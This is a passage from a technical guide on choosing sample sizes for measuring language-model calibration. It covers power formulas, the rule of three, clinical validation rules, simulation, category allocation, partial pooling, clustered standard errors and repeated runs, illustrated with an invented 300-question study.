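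The formula for the gap follows from two conditions. If the model is calibrated, the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{v/n}$, and a test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is $\delta$, the estimates scatter around $\delta$, and 80% of them are higher than $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. The study has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the threshold for significance:

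$$\delta-0.84\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

Miller derives the same expression for the difference between two models, with a different variance in place of $v$. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the study needs about a third more questions.

For the accuracy in a single bin, the aim is usually an interval of a chosen half-width $w$. If a share $s$ of all answers has the stated confidence $p$, then

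$$n_{\text{bin}}=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}, \qquad n=\frac{n_{\text{bin}}}{s}.$$

This uses the textbook interval, but for the bin sizes in the table below the Wilson interval has nearly the same width.

A third kind of claim is that the model is well calibrated. A non-significant gap is not enough for this, so researchers need the whole 95% interval to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A perfectly calibrated model passes that test 80% of the time if

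$$n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,v}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{10.5\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

### The numbers for the invented study

The table applies these formulas to the invented model's mix of confidences.

| Aim | Answers that count | Answers required | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 10 points | All | 104 | 104 |
| Detect a gap of 5 points | All | 416 | 416 |
| Detect a gap of 3 points | All | 1,160 | 1,160 |
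| Show that the gap is under 5 points | All | 560 | 560 |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence, ±5 points | One in 3 | 138 | 415 |
| Accuracy at 80% confidence, ±5 points | One in 5 | 246 | 1,230 |
| Accuracy at 50% confidence, ±10 points | One in 15 | 96 | 1,440 |

The error is squared in every formula, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The 50% level needs the most questions, even with a half-width twice as large, because so few answers fall there. The number that do also varies by chance. With 1,440 questions, the 50% bin would usually hold between about 77 and 115 answers, and with 77 the half-width would be 11 points. Researchers interested in this level should select questions for it, as described earlier, instead of writing 1,440 at random.

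The first three rows slightly understate the number of questions needed. They use the variance for a calibrated model, but an overconfident model makes more mistakes than its confidence implies, and its results vary more. If the model is overconfident by 5 points at every level, the number rises from 416 to about 440, or to about 510 if the test uses the standard deviation of the observed differences instead. The correction is larger for a model whose confidence is nearly always high. If every answer has a stated confidence of 95%, the simple formula gives 149 questions for a 5-point gap, and the corrected one gives about 185.

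The formula can also be solved for the smallest gap that a fixed number of questions can detect with 80% power, which is about 6 points for 300 questions. With the corrected variance, the invented study had a 65% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, 48% for 4 points and 31% for 3. Its observed gap of +3.8 ± 4.1 points, a range that includes zero, is therefore unsurprising even if the model really is overconfident by 4 points.

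### Wrong answers are the scarce resource

A model that scores 96% on 200 questions gets eight wrong. The standard error of its accuracy is 1.4 points, which is large given that such a model can be overconfident by at most 4 points. The study therefore depends on how well it measures the error rate, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 2.0% to 7.7%.

Suppose the model is 98% confident in each of 200 answers and gets eight wrong, twice the four errors its confidence implies. A calibrated model would make eight or more errors about 5% of the time, so this result is only borderline evidence that the model's errors are really twice as common as it claims.

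Dividing the errors by confidence level leaves even fewer in each group. Suppose the model gave 150 answers at 99% confidence and 50 at 87%. If it is calibrated, it should make on average 1.5 errors in the first group and 6.5 in the second. Three errors in the first group would be twice the expected number, but a calibrated model would make at least three there in 19% of samples. Marking mistakes also matter. If eight answers are marked wrong and one of them is actually correct, that mistake accounts for an eighth of the measured error rate.

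A formula from medical statistics gives the precision in terms of errors. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use the ratio of observed to expected events, where an event is an outcome such as a death. If $O$ is the number of events and $\phi$ their share of all cases, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of about

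$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{O}}.$$

If the event is a wrong answer and errors are rare, $1-\phi$ is close to 1, and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of errors. Eight errors determine the ratio to within a factor of 2 in either direction, 25 to within about 1.5, and 100 to within about 1.2. For a model that is right 96% of the time, collecting 100 errors requires about 2,500 questions.

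*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) cites a study that tested a model for predicting deaths after chest surgery on 155 patients, of whom eight died. The study scored the model's ranking of patients by risk at 0.95 out of 1, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. Collins and his co-authors call conclusions from such limited data misleading.

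Harder questions produce more errors per question, but they help only if they belong to the target population. If accuracy is very low, right answers are scarce instead. The invented study had 67 wrong answers and 233 right ones, so the number of wrong answers limits what it can measure.

### The rule of three for claims near certainty

Some claims concern answers that are almost never wrong, and a test may find no errors among them at all. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

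$$(1-e)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-e)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so

$$e\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a model makes no errors in 300 answers, its error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. This bound is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of the two-sided intervals used for bins.

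All 300 answers must come from the group that the claim is about. In the invented study, only 60 answers had a stated confidence of 95%. Even if all 60 had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 5%, the rate the model's confidence already implied.

Each error raises the number of answers needed to keep the bound at 1%, to about 475 with one error and about 630 with two. The model also has to be considerably better than the bound to be likely to pass. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would answer 300 questions without a mistake only 5% of the time, while a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. The rule therefore suits claims such as "at least 99% of these answers are right". It is a poor test of whether a stated confidence of 99% is accurate, because a calibrated model should make about three errors in 300 answers.

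A single error among answers given at exactly 100% confidence shows that the model is miscalibrated at that level, but no number of right answers can prove that it never makes an error there. These answers also distort the planning formula, because their $p(1-p)$ is zero, which lowers $v$. Researchers should plan with an accuracy they find plausible for this group, such as 97%, instead of the stated 100%.

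### Rules from clinical risk models

Medical researchers have studied sample sizes for calibration longer than AI researchers have. A clinical risk model gives each patient a probability of some event, and an external validation compares these probabilities with what happens to new patients. The usual advice is at least 100 events, or 200 for more detailed work.

Much of the evidence for the number 100 comes from resampling. Collins and his colleagues tested six models that predict heart disease or diabetes on samples from the records of more than two million patients in British general practice. They drew 10,000 samples at each size, from 5 to 1,000 events. With about 100 events, the average estimates were close to their true values, but individual estimates still varied widely. Measuring calibration took more events than measuring ranking. They recommended at least 100 events and preferably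 200 or more. For one model, even samples with 1,000 events did not fully show how far it overestimated high risks.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, suggested at least 200 events and 200 non-events. They distinguish four levels of calibration:

- Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the overall event rate, as a calibration gap of zero does.
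- Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate overall.
- Moderate calibration requires the event rate to match the prediction at every predicted risk, which is the definition of calibration used for language models here.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider unrealistic.

Their figure of 200 is for moderate calibration, which they check with a flexible curve. These curves were unstable in simulated validations with 100 patients. They say a simpler assessment may be preferable for small samples.

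Riley and colleagues (2021) reject fixed counts and calculate the sample size from the model and the setting. One of their formulas concerns the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of each predicted probability $p$, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. A calibrated model has a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

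The slope usually requires the most data. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in deep veins, estimating the slope with an interval of 0.9 to 1.1 required 2,407 patients, about 529 of them with clots. The formula behind that figure gives about 3,900 questions for the invented study, because its stated confidences cover a narrower range, which makes the slope harder to estimate. With 300 questions, the interval for a calibrated model's slope would have a half-width of 0.36.

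The older rules can be converted to numbers of questions by counting each wrong answer as an event. At the invented study's error rate, about 450 questions are needed to get 100 wrong answers, and about 900 to get 200. For a model with 96% accuracy, the numbers are 2,500 and 5,000. The 450 is close to the number needed to detect a 5-point gap, but that is a coincidence of this error rate and gap size. A study looking for a 10-point gap would need far fewer wrong answers.

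Several assumptions behind the clinical rules do not fit language models well. Clinical predictions usually vary continuously, while a model's stated confidences are a few round numbers. A stated confidence of 100% also has infinite log-odds. Clinical events are often rare, so the rules were partly meant to ensure that a large study still had enough of them. One dataset that Collins and his co-authors drew had 100 events and 1,753 non-events. The rules also assume that the patients represent the target population, which is harder to ensure with questions that somebody wrote.

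The ratio of observed to expected events also depends on which outcome counts as the event. The invented model made 67 errors when its confidence implied 55.5, a ratio of 1.21 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.49. Counting right answers gives 233 against an expected 244.5, a ratio of 0.95 with an interval from 0.90 to 1.01. Both ratios describe the same gap of +3.8 points, but the ratio for errors looks much worse.

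Choosing the target precision is as important as choosing the formula. In the 2021 paper's example, where 10% of patients have the event, an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the ratio requires 3,461 patients, while an interval of about 0.71 to 1.41 requires only 294. The narrower interval corresponds to an error of 1 percentage point in the event rate, so a target that looks modest as a ratio can be much stricter than the study requires.

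The old counts are most useful as a warning that a study with eight or twenty errors is too small to measure calibration by confidence level well, however many questions it includes. The formula for the claim being tested is a better way to set the number of questions.

### Planning by simulation

For some measures, there is no convenient formula. ECE is one, because its distribution depends on the bins and on the size of the error in each. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, describe a general procedure that works for any measure. Adapted to stated confidence, it has six steps:

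1. Choose a starting number of questions, such as 300.
2. Draw that many stated confidences from the distribution found in the pilot.
3. Assume a true accuracy at each confidence level, such as 5 points below the stated confidence, and draw a right or wrong outcome for every answer.
4. Calculate the measure, with its test or interval, exactly as the study will.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, and record how often the test detects the error or how wide the interval is on average.
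6. Change the number of questions and start again, until the power or width reaches the target.

With 500 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a final run with several thousand is worthwhile. Researchers should also run the procedure for a perfectly calibrated model. If a test at the 5% level rejects calibration in 12% of these samples, the test is faulty and its estimated power is unreliable.

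The number of questions needed can depend considerably on the measure used. Suppose the invented model is overconfident by 5 points at every level, and the study rejects calibration when the ECE is higher than in 95% of samples from a calibrated model. Normal approximations to the counts in each bin, used here instead of random draws, give this test a power of about 50% with 300 questions and 80% with about 600. A test based on the gap needs about 440 questions to reach 80%.

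A different pattern of errors reverses the ranking. Suppose the model is underconfident by 10 points on answers given at 50% to 70%, accurate at 80%, and overconfident by 5 points at 90% and 95%. With the invented study's mix, it gets 8 more answers right than expected in the low bins and 8 fewer in the high ones, so the true gap is exactly zero and the gap test could not detect the problem with any number of questions. The chi-square test across bins would detect it with 80% power at about 430 questions. Researchers who suspect such a pattern should include it in the simulation before choosing a single measure.

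Simulated reliability diagrams can also show whether a planned study is large enough. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend plotting the calibration curves from 100 or 200 simulated datasets together. They did this for a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming it was perfectly calibrated. With 100 patients, the curves ranged from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. With 949 patients, the sample size they had calculated for estimating the calibration slope, the spread was about 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the plot. With 2,137 patients, it was still about 5 to 10 points, an improvement they thought hard to justify given the cost.

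This kind of plot is useful because few people have an intuition for the standard error of a slope. It also shows which confidence levels have the most uncertainty. A wide spread at 50% confidence may be acceptable if the curves are close together around 90%, where a product will act on the answers.

### Scoring against known probabilities

If researchers know the true probability $q$ that each answer is correct, as in LifeEval, they need fewer questions.

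The benefit follows from splitting the variance in two, as Miller does for accuracy scores. For the difference between confidence $p$ and outcome $y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(p-y)=\operatorname{Var}(p-q)+\operatorname{E}\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr].$$

The first term is how much the model's error varies between questions. The second is the noise from the outcomes, which disappears when $q$ replaces $y$. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, removing this noise cuts the variance of the accuracy estimate by two thirds.

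The saving can be larger for a calibration gap. In the invented study, the differences between confidence and outcome have a variance of 0.159, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 questions. Suppose instead that $q$ is known for every question, and that the difference between confidence and $q$ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance is then $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, and the same formula gives 71 questions. In the 80% bin, a half-width of 5 points would take 35 answers instead of 246.

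These numbers depend on how much the model's errors vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 5-point gap would take 196 questions. A pilot can estimate this standard deviation, again without anyone marking answers right or wrong.

The method works only for questions about chance events whose probabilities can be calculated, such as ages at death, dice or card draws. A trivia answer is either right or wrong, and no table gives the probability that a model would get it right. For multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns internally to the correct option. This removes the randomness in which option the model picks, but requires access to those probabilities. It also changes what is scored, because the stated confidence refers to the one answer the model gave.

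## Spreading questions over categories, sources and repeated runs

The planning formulas so far treat the questions as a single pool of independent items that the model answers once each. The 300 questions in the invented study might instead cover several subjects, come from a small number of passages, or go to the model more than once. Each of these choices affects the precision of the measured calibration gap, and some also affect its value.

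### A separate gap for each category

Suppose the 300 questions consist of 75 in each of four subjects, and the model's mix of confidences is about the same in all four. The standard error of the gap in one subject is $\sqrt{0.133/75}$, or 4.2 points, twice as large as for the whole study. The subject results might look like this:

| Subject | Correct | Calibration gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
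| History | 63 of 75 | −2.5 | −10.7 to +5.7 |
| Science | 60 of 75 | +1.5 | −6.7 to +9.7 |
| Medicine | 57 of 75 | +5.5 | −2.7 to +13.7 |
| Law | 53 of 75 | +10.8 | +2.6 to +19.1 |

Only the interval for law excludes zero, but this doesn't show that the model is more overconfident in law than in medicine. That comparison requires a test of the difference between the two gaps, which is 5.3 points. The variances of the gaps add, so the difference has a standard error of 5.9 points and a half-width of about 12, and its interval includes zero.

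The same addition doubles the variance in the planning formula. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two categories with 80% power, each category needs

$$n_{\text{category}}\approx\frac{7.85\times 2v}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $v$ is again the average of $p(1-p)$. For a difference of 10 points, that is about 208 questions in each category, or more than 800 for four subjects. Detecting a 10-point gap in a single category takes only 104. With 75 questions per subject, the study would detect a true 10-point difference between two chosen subjects only 39% of the time, and the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is 17 points.

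Splitting each category again by confidence level leaves very few answers in each group. With 75 questions, a subject would have only about 5 answers at 50% confidence, 6 at 60% and 9 at 70%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude all three groups. A study of this size can usually support at most one overall gap between confidence and accuracy for each subject.

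### Opposite errors hidden in a good total

Even imprecise category results are worth having, because a model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in every category. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model states 80% confidence for every answer. It answers 65% of one group of questions correctly and 95% of another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition. But for someone who only asks questions from the first group, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

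They therefore propose a stricter definition, which requires calibration within each group $g$:

$$P(\text{answer correct}\mid\text{stated confidence}=p,\ \text{group}=g)=p.$$

A calibration error based on this definition averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy over every combination of group and confidence level. In the example it is 15 points, while the ordinary ECE is zero. But in a small study, the extra cells inflate this error by chance. Four subjects and six confidence levels make 24 cells, and the chance-level ECE for 300 questions would rise from 4 points to about 8. Manggala and colleagues suggest at least 50 answers per bin when correcting a model's confidences group by group, so a subject with 75 answers would have only one bin.

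In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) reported a similar pattern in real data. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and took the models' internal probabilities as confidence. In one example, the ECE for five subjects combined was 0.02. Each subject alone had a higher ECE than the combined figure, with virology 250% higher. For LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, the ECE over all 57 subjects was lower than for most subjects separately.

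Part of that pattern would appear even in a model with no hidden errors, because chance alone produces a higher ECE in smaller samples. The median MMLU subject has 173 questions, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). With the invented study's confidences and bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 5 points in a subject of that size and far less over all subjects combined. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their calibration curves jagged, and they found the same pattern in a second dataset with larger samples. Signed gaps for each subject would show more directly whether overconfidence in some subjects cancels underconfidence in others.

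Opposite errors are easiest to find when the study has only two groups. If half the questions have a gap of $+\delta$ and the other half a gap of $-\delta$, the difference between the halves is $2\delta$. Its standard error is also twice that of the overall gap, so a study can detect these opposite errors as easily as an overall gap of $\delta$. With 300 questions, it can detect errors of about 6 points in each direction. The researchers must choose the two groups before they see the results, because afterwards they could split almost any set of answers into an overconfident half and an underconfident half.

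### Equal and proportional allocation

The four invented subjects have equal numbers of questions, but the target population may contain far more of some than of others. Suppose that half of all real questions concern history, 30% science, 15% law and 5% medicine. The overall gap should then weight each subject's gap $g_c$ by its share $W_c$:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_c W_c\,g_c,\qquad \text{SE}^2=\sum_c W_c^2\,\text{SE}_c^2.$$

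This gives +1.1 points instead of the unweighted +3.8, because history, where the model is slightly underconfident, counts for more. The half-width rises from 4.1 to 5.0 points. Weighting answers unequally makes the overall figure less precise, so these 300 questions are only as informative for that figure as 205 drawn in proportion.

Proportional allocation matches the number of questions on each subject to its share from the start. This gives the most precise overall gap when the subjects have similar mixes of confidence, but it leaves only 15 questions on medicine. A common compromise in surveys is to make the number of questions proportional to the square root of the share. The table compares the three allocations, with the half-width of the gap in brackets.

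| Subject | Share of target population | Equal | Proportional | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 50% | 75 (±8.2) | 150 (±5.8) | 114 (±6.7) |
| Science | 30% | 75 (±8.2) | 90 (±7.5) | 88 (±7.6) |
| Law | 15% | 75 (±8.2) | 45 (±10.6) | 62 (±9.1) |
| Medicine | 5% | 75 (±8.2) | 15 (±18.4) | 36 (±11.9) |
| Overall, weighted | 100% | 300 (±5.0) | 300 (±4.1) | 300 (±4.3) |

The square-root rule makes the overall figure only slightly less precise and the result for medicine much more useful. Equal allocation is best if the study mainly compares subjects, and proportional allocation is best if only the overall figure matters.

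Results also vary more in some categories than in others. If a model states about 95% confidence in one subject and about 60% in another, the second has about five times the variance, so it needs five times as many questions to measure its gap equally well. For the most precise overall figure, the best allocation is proportional to each category's share times its standard deviation, which gives the second subject about 2.2 times as many questions relative to its share. A pilot can supply these standard deviations even if its answers haven't been marked.

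Many benchmarks have categories of uneven size for reasons unrelated to real use. MMLU's subjects range from 91 to 1,534 questions. With the invented study's confidences, the interval around the gap would have a half-width of 7.5 points in the smallest subject and 1.8 in the largest. A plain average over all questions would also give the largest subject 17 times the weight of the smallest, regardless of what users ask.

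The weights matter most when categories have very different gaps. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found larger gaps on open questions than on closed ones. For the medium-sized models' stated confidence, ECE averaged 0.24 on closed questions and 0.42 on open ones. An overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of formats, as it did on the mix of science and logic questions earlier.

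Researchers often have to guess the shares. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each share a probability distribution when the pattern of use is uncertain. A simpler check is to recalculate the total with other plausible shares. If law made up 30% of the invented target population and history 35%, the gap would be +3.1 points instead of +1.1. A study whose conclusion depends on such a change should report both figures.

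### Testing many categories

The 13.3-point difference between law and history is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It exceeds the half-width of 12 points for a single pair, but four categories make six possible pairs, and people naturally notice the most extreme one. If all four subjects had the same true gap, the highest and lowest results would still differ by at least 13.3 points in about 11% of studies. A Bonferroni correction for six pairs raises the half-width to about 16 points.

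A single test of whether the categories differ at all avoids choosing a pair. It compares each category's gap with the average gap $\bar g$:

$$Q=\sum_c\frac{(g_c-\bar g)^2}{\text{SE}_c^2}.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gap, with each category's gap weighted by $1/\text{SE}_c^2$. It equals the plain average when the categories are equally precise. If the true gaps are equal, $Q$ follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of categories minus one. In the example, $Q$ is 5.5 on three degrees of freedom. Four subjects with the same true gap would produce a value at least this high in about 14% of studies, so there is no good evidence that the subjects' true gaps differ.

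Testing each subject's gap against zero is a separate analysis that needs a correction for four tests. With that correction, the half-width is 10.5 points, so the 10.8-point gap in law is barely significant. The study would therefore have borderline evidence of overconfidence in law, but not enough to show that calibration is worse in law than in the other subjects.

The problem grows with the number of categories. A perfectly calibrated model tested separately on 57 subjects would show about three significant gaps by chance, and comparing the subjects with each other would involve 1,596 pairs. As with bins, an ordinary confidence interval is suitable for a subject or contrast named before the study, such as recall against reasoning. The other comparisons can only suggest what to test next.

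### Partial pooling

Researchers usually have two obvious estimates for a small category. They can use its own gap, which is noisy, or the average gap over all categories, which ignores any real difference. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$g_c^{\text{pooled}}=\bar g+B_c\,(g_c-\bar g),\qquad B_c=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_c^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true gaps between categories. If the categories really differ a lot, $B_c$ is close to 1 and each category keeps its own estimate. If sampling error could explain most of the observed differences, $B_c$ is close to 0 and all the estimates move towards the average.

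In the invented study, the four observed gaps have a variance of 32.4 square points. Sampling error accounts for about 17.7 of that, which leaves 14.7 for $\tau^2$, so $B_c$ is 0.45. The estimates change as follows:

| Subject | Own gap (points) | Partially pooled gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| History | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| Science | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| Medicine | +5.5 | +4.6 |
| Law | +10.8 | +7.0 |

The pooled estimate for law is lower because the highest of four noisy results is probably too high. When categories differ in size, pooling changes the estimates for the smallest ones most. If $\tau^2$ were the same under proportional allocation, the estimate for medicine, with 15 questions, would keep 14% of its distance from the average, and the estimate for history, with 150, would keep 62%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has enough data, and also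 describes it as most useful when sample sizes are uneven.

The main weakness of partial pooling here is that four categories are barely enough to estimate $\tau^2$. The 95% interval for $\tau$ in the example runs from zero to about 21 points, so the data are compatible with both complete pooling and no pooling. A full Bayesian model includes this uncertainty in the final intervals, but its results then depend heavily on the prior for $\tau$. Partial pooling also assumes there is no reason in advance to expect a particular category to differ from the others. If a pilot had found many invented citations in law, for example, pulling the law estimate towards those for history and science would hide part of the problem.

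Pooled estimates are also a poor basis for the overall figure. With the shares above, they give a weighted gap of +2.6 points instead of +1.1, largely because pooling moves the history estimate towards an average that weights law and history equally. The unpooled gaps are safer for the total, which is already less noisy than the individual category gaps.

### Questions that share a source

All of these standard errors assume that the questions are independent. Answers to questions from the same passage, template or document tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to the same number of questions from separate sources.

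To see how much less, write $d$ for the confidence on a question minus its outcome. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $d$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two questions from the same source. The sum of $d$ over the $m$ questions from one source has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Different sources are independent, so the average over all $n$ questions has variance

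$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. With 300 questions from 30 passages, $m$ is 10. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 questions are as informative as about 158 independent ones. The standard error of the invented study's gap would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 points.

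The next table shows what 300 questions are worth for different numbers of sources.

| Sources × questions per source | $\rho=0.03$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 × 3 | 283 | 250 | 125 |
| 60 × 5 | 268 | 214 | 79 |
| 30 × 10 | 236 | 158 | 41 |
| 10 × 30 | 160 | 77 | 14 |

Even a small correlation between questions from the same source matters if each source supplies many questions, and adding questions to the same sources brings diminishing returns. With 30 passages and $\rho = 0.1$, twenty questions per passage give as much information as about 207 independent questions, and adding more questions per passage could never raise that figure above 300. Spreading the same 600 questions over 60 passages, with ten questions each, raises it to about 316.

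If the sources supply different numbers of questions, the large ones reduce the effective sample size further. The formula then uses $\sum_j m_j^2/n$ in place of $m$, where $m_j$ is the number of questions from source $j$. If half of the 30 passages had 5 questions and the other half had 15, the study would be equivalent to about 140 independent questions instead of 158.

Paraphrases of one question are an extreme case of questions that share a source. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training changes a model's behaviour, using 30 basic questions in six wordings each. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent units, and notes that halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many basic questions. A calibration study that rewords 50 questions six times should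 likewise be planned as a study of 50 questions, with somewhat less noise in each.

### Clustered standard errors

After the study, a clustered standard error can account for shared sources without a separate estimate of $\rho$. For the calibration gap it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2},$$

where $c$ now stands for a source and $\bar d$ is the overall gap. The formula adds up the deviations within each source before squaring them. If the errors in a source all point the same way, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

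Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the unclustered one on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into many languages. On DROP, another reading test, it was 3.05 times as large. The square of this ratio is the design effect, so the DROP questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions.

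This method needs a reasonable number of sources, because it estimates the variation between them from the sample. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly it fails when there are few. In one experiment, a small open model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and tested the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates and serves the same purpose as a clustered standard error.

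| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

Accuracy varied more than three times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the ordinary intervals were about equally wide. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so a second variant added little information.

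The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, with a median of 0.034 over 129 publicly submitted systems. Even so, 40 tasks split evenly between two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a standard deviation slightly below that of a random sample, partly because only ten repositories have at least five tasks and the sample included eight of them.

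The cluster bootstrap was unreliable when the tasks came from few repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Questions about a single long document would have the same problem, and no analysis of them could show how the model performs on other documents.

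### Taking the correlation from other data

To correct the ordinary interval, Qiu estimates $\rho$ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results, then multiplies the interval's width by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic samples drawn from 10 to 50 templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even for samples from a single repository. For planning, results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as results from ten. A pilot on GSM-Symbolic needed problems from at least 15 original questions. The pilot and the main study must not share sources, because the overlap would make the method look more accurate than it is.

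The textbook design effect can also be inaccurate when the pool of sources is small. On GSM-Symbolic, the predicted standard deviation grew by a factor of 2.8 when the number of templates fell from 100 to 10, but the measured factor was 3.5. The sets of 100 templates contained much of the pool, so they were more alike than they would be if drawn from a very large pool, as in the formula. Adjusting the formula for a finite pool gave a factor of 3.49.

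Categories should not be treated as sources. Qiu grouped problems from another mathematics test, MATH-500, by subject and level, and found an apparent correlation of 0.40 within groups. But that variation came from changing the mix of subjects and levels between samples. When the mix was fixed, the ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The researchers in the invented study fix the number of questions in each of the four subjects, so they should estimate $\rho$ from differences between passages within a subject.

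Qiu's figures, like Miller's ratios, concern accuracy or similar scores. The design effect of a calibration gap depends instead on how strongly confidence minus correctness is correlated between questions in the same group, such as those about one passage. Researchers have to estimate this correlation separately. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, the correlation equals the one for correctness. If its confidence drops on harder passages, that drop offsets part of the drop in accuracy, and the correlation is lower. The correlation can also be higher, for instance if a misleading passage raises confidence and lowers accuracy.

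The estimate is simple when every source has the same number of questions. In the invented study, the differences between confidence and outcome have a variance of 0.159. If the questions were independent, the gaps for ten-question passages would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.159/10}$, or 12.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 17.4 points, the design effect is the ratio of the observed variance to the variance expected under independence, which is 1.9. Solving $1+9\rho=1.9$ then gives a $\rho$ of 0.1. With only 30 passages, the 95% interval for this design effect runs from about 1.2 to 3.4, so it is better to plan with a pessimistic value or to avoid the problem by taking one or two questions from each source.

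### Question noise and answer noise

Researchers who can't afford more questions often run the same ones several times. This helps because a model may give different answers to one question, or state a different confidence. For the difference $d$ on a randomly chosen question, the total variance splits into two parts, much as it did for questions with known probabilities:

$$\operatorname{Var}(d)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\operatorname{E}[d\mid\text{question}]\bigr)}_{\text{question noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(d\mid\text{question})\bigr]}_{\text{answer noise}}.$$

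Question noise comes from which questions the study happens to include, and answer noise from the varying responses to the same question. Averaging over $K$ runs divides only the answer noise by $K$. If $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the two parts, then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_A^2/K}{n}}.$$

If 30% of the variance in the invented study is answer noise, three runs cut the total variance to $0.7+0.3/3$, or 80% of its original value, and the standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.9 points. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points. Asking three times as many questions once each would reduce it to 1.2.

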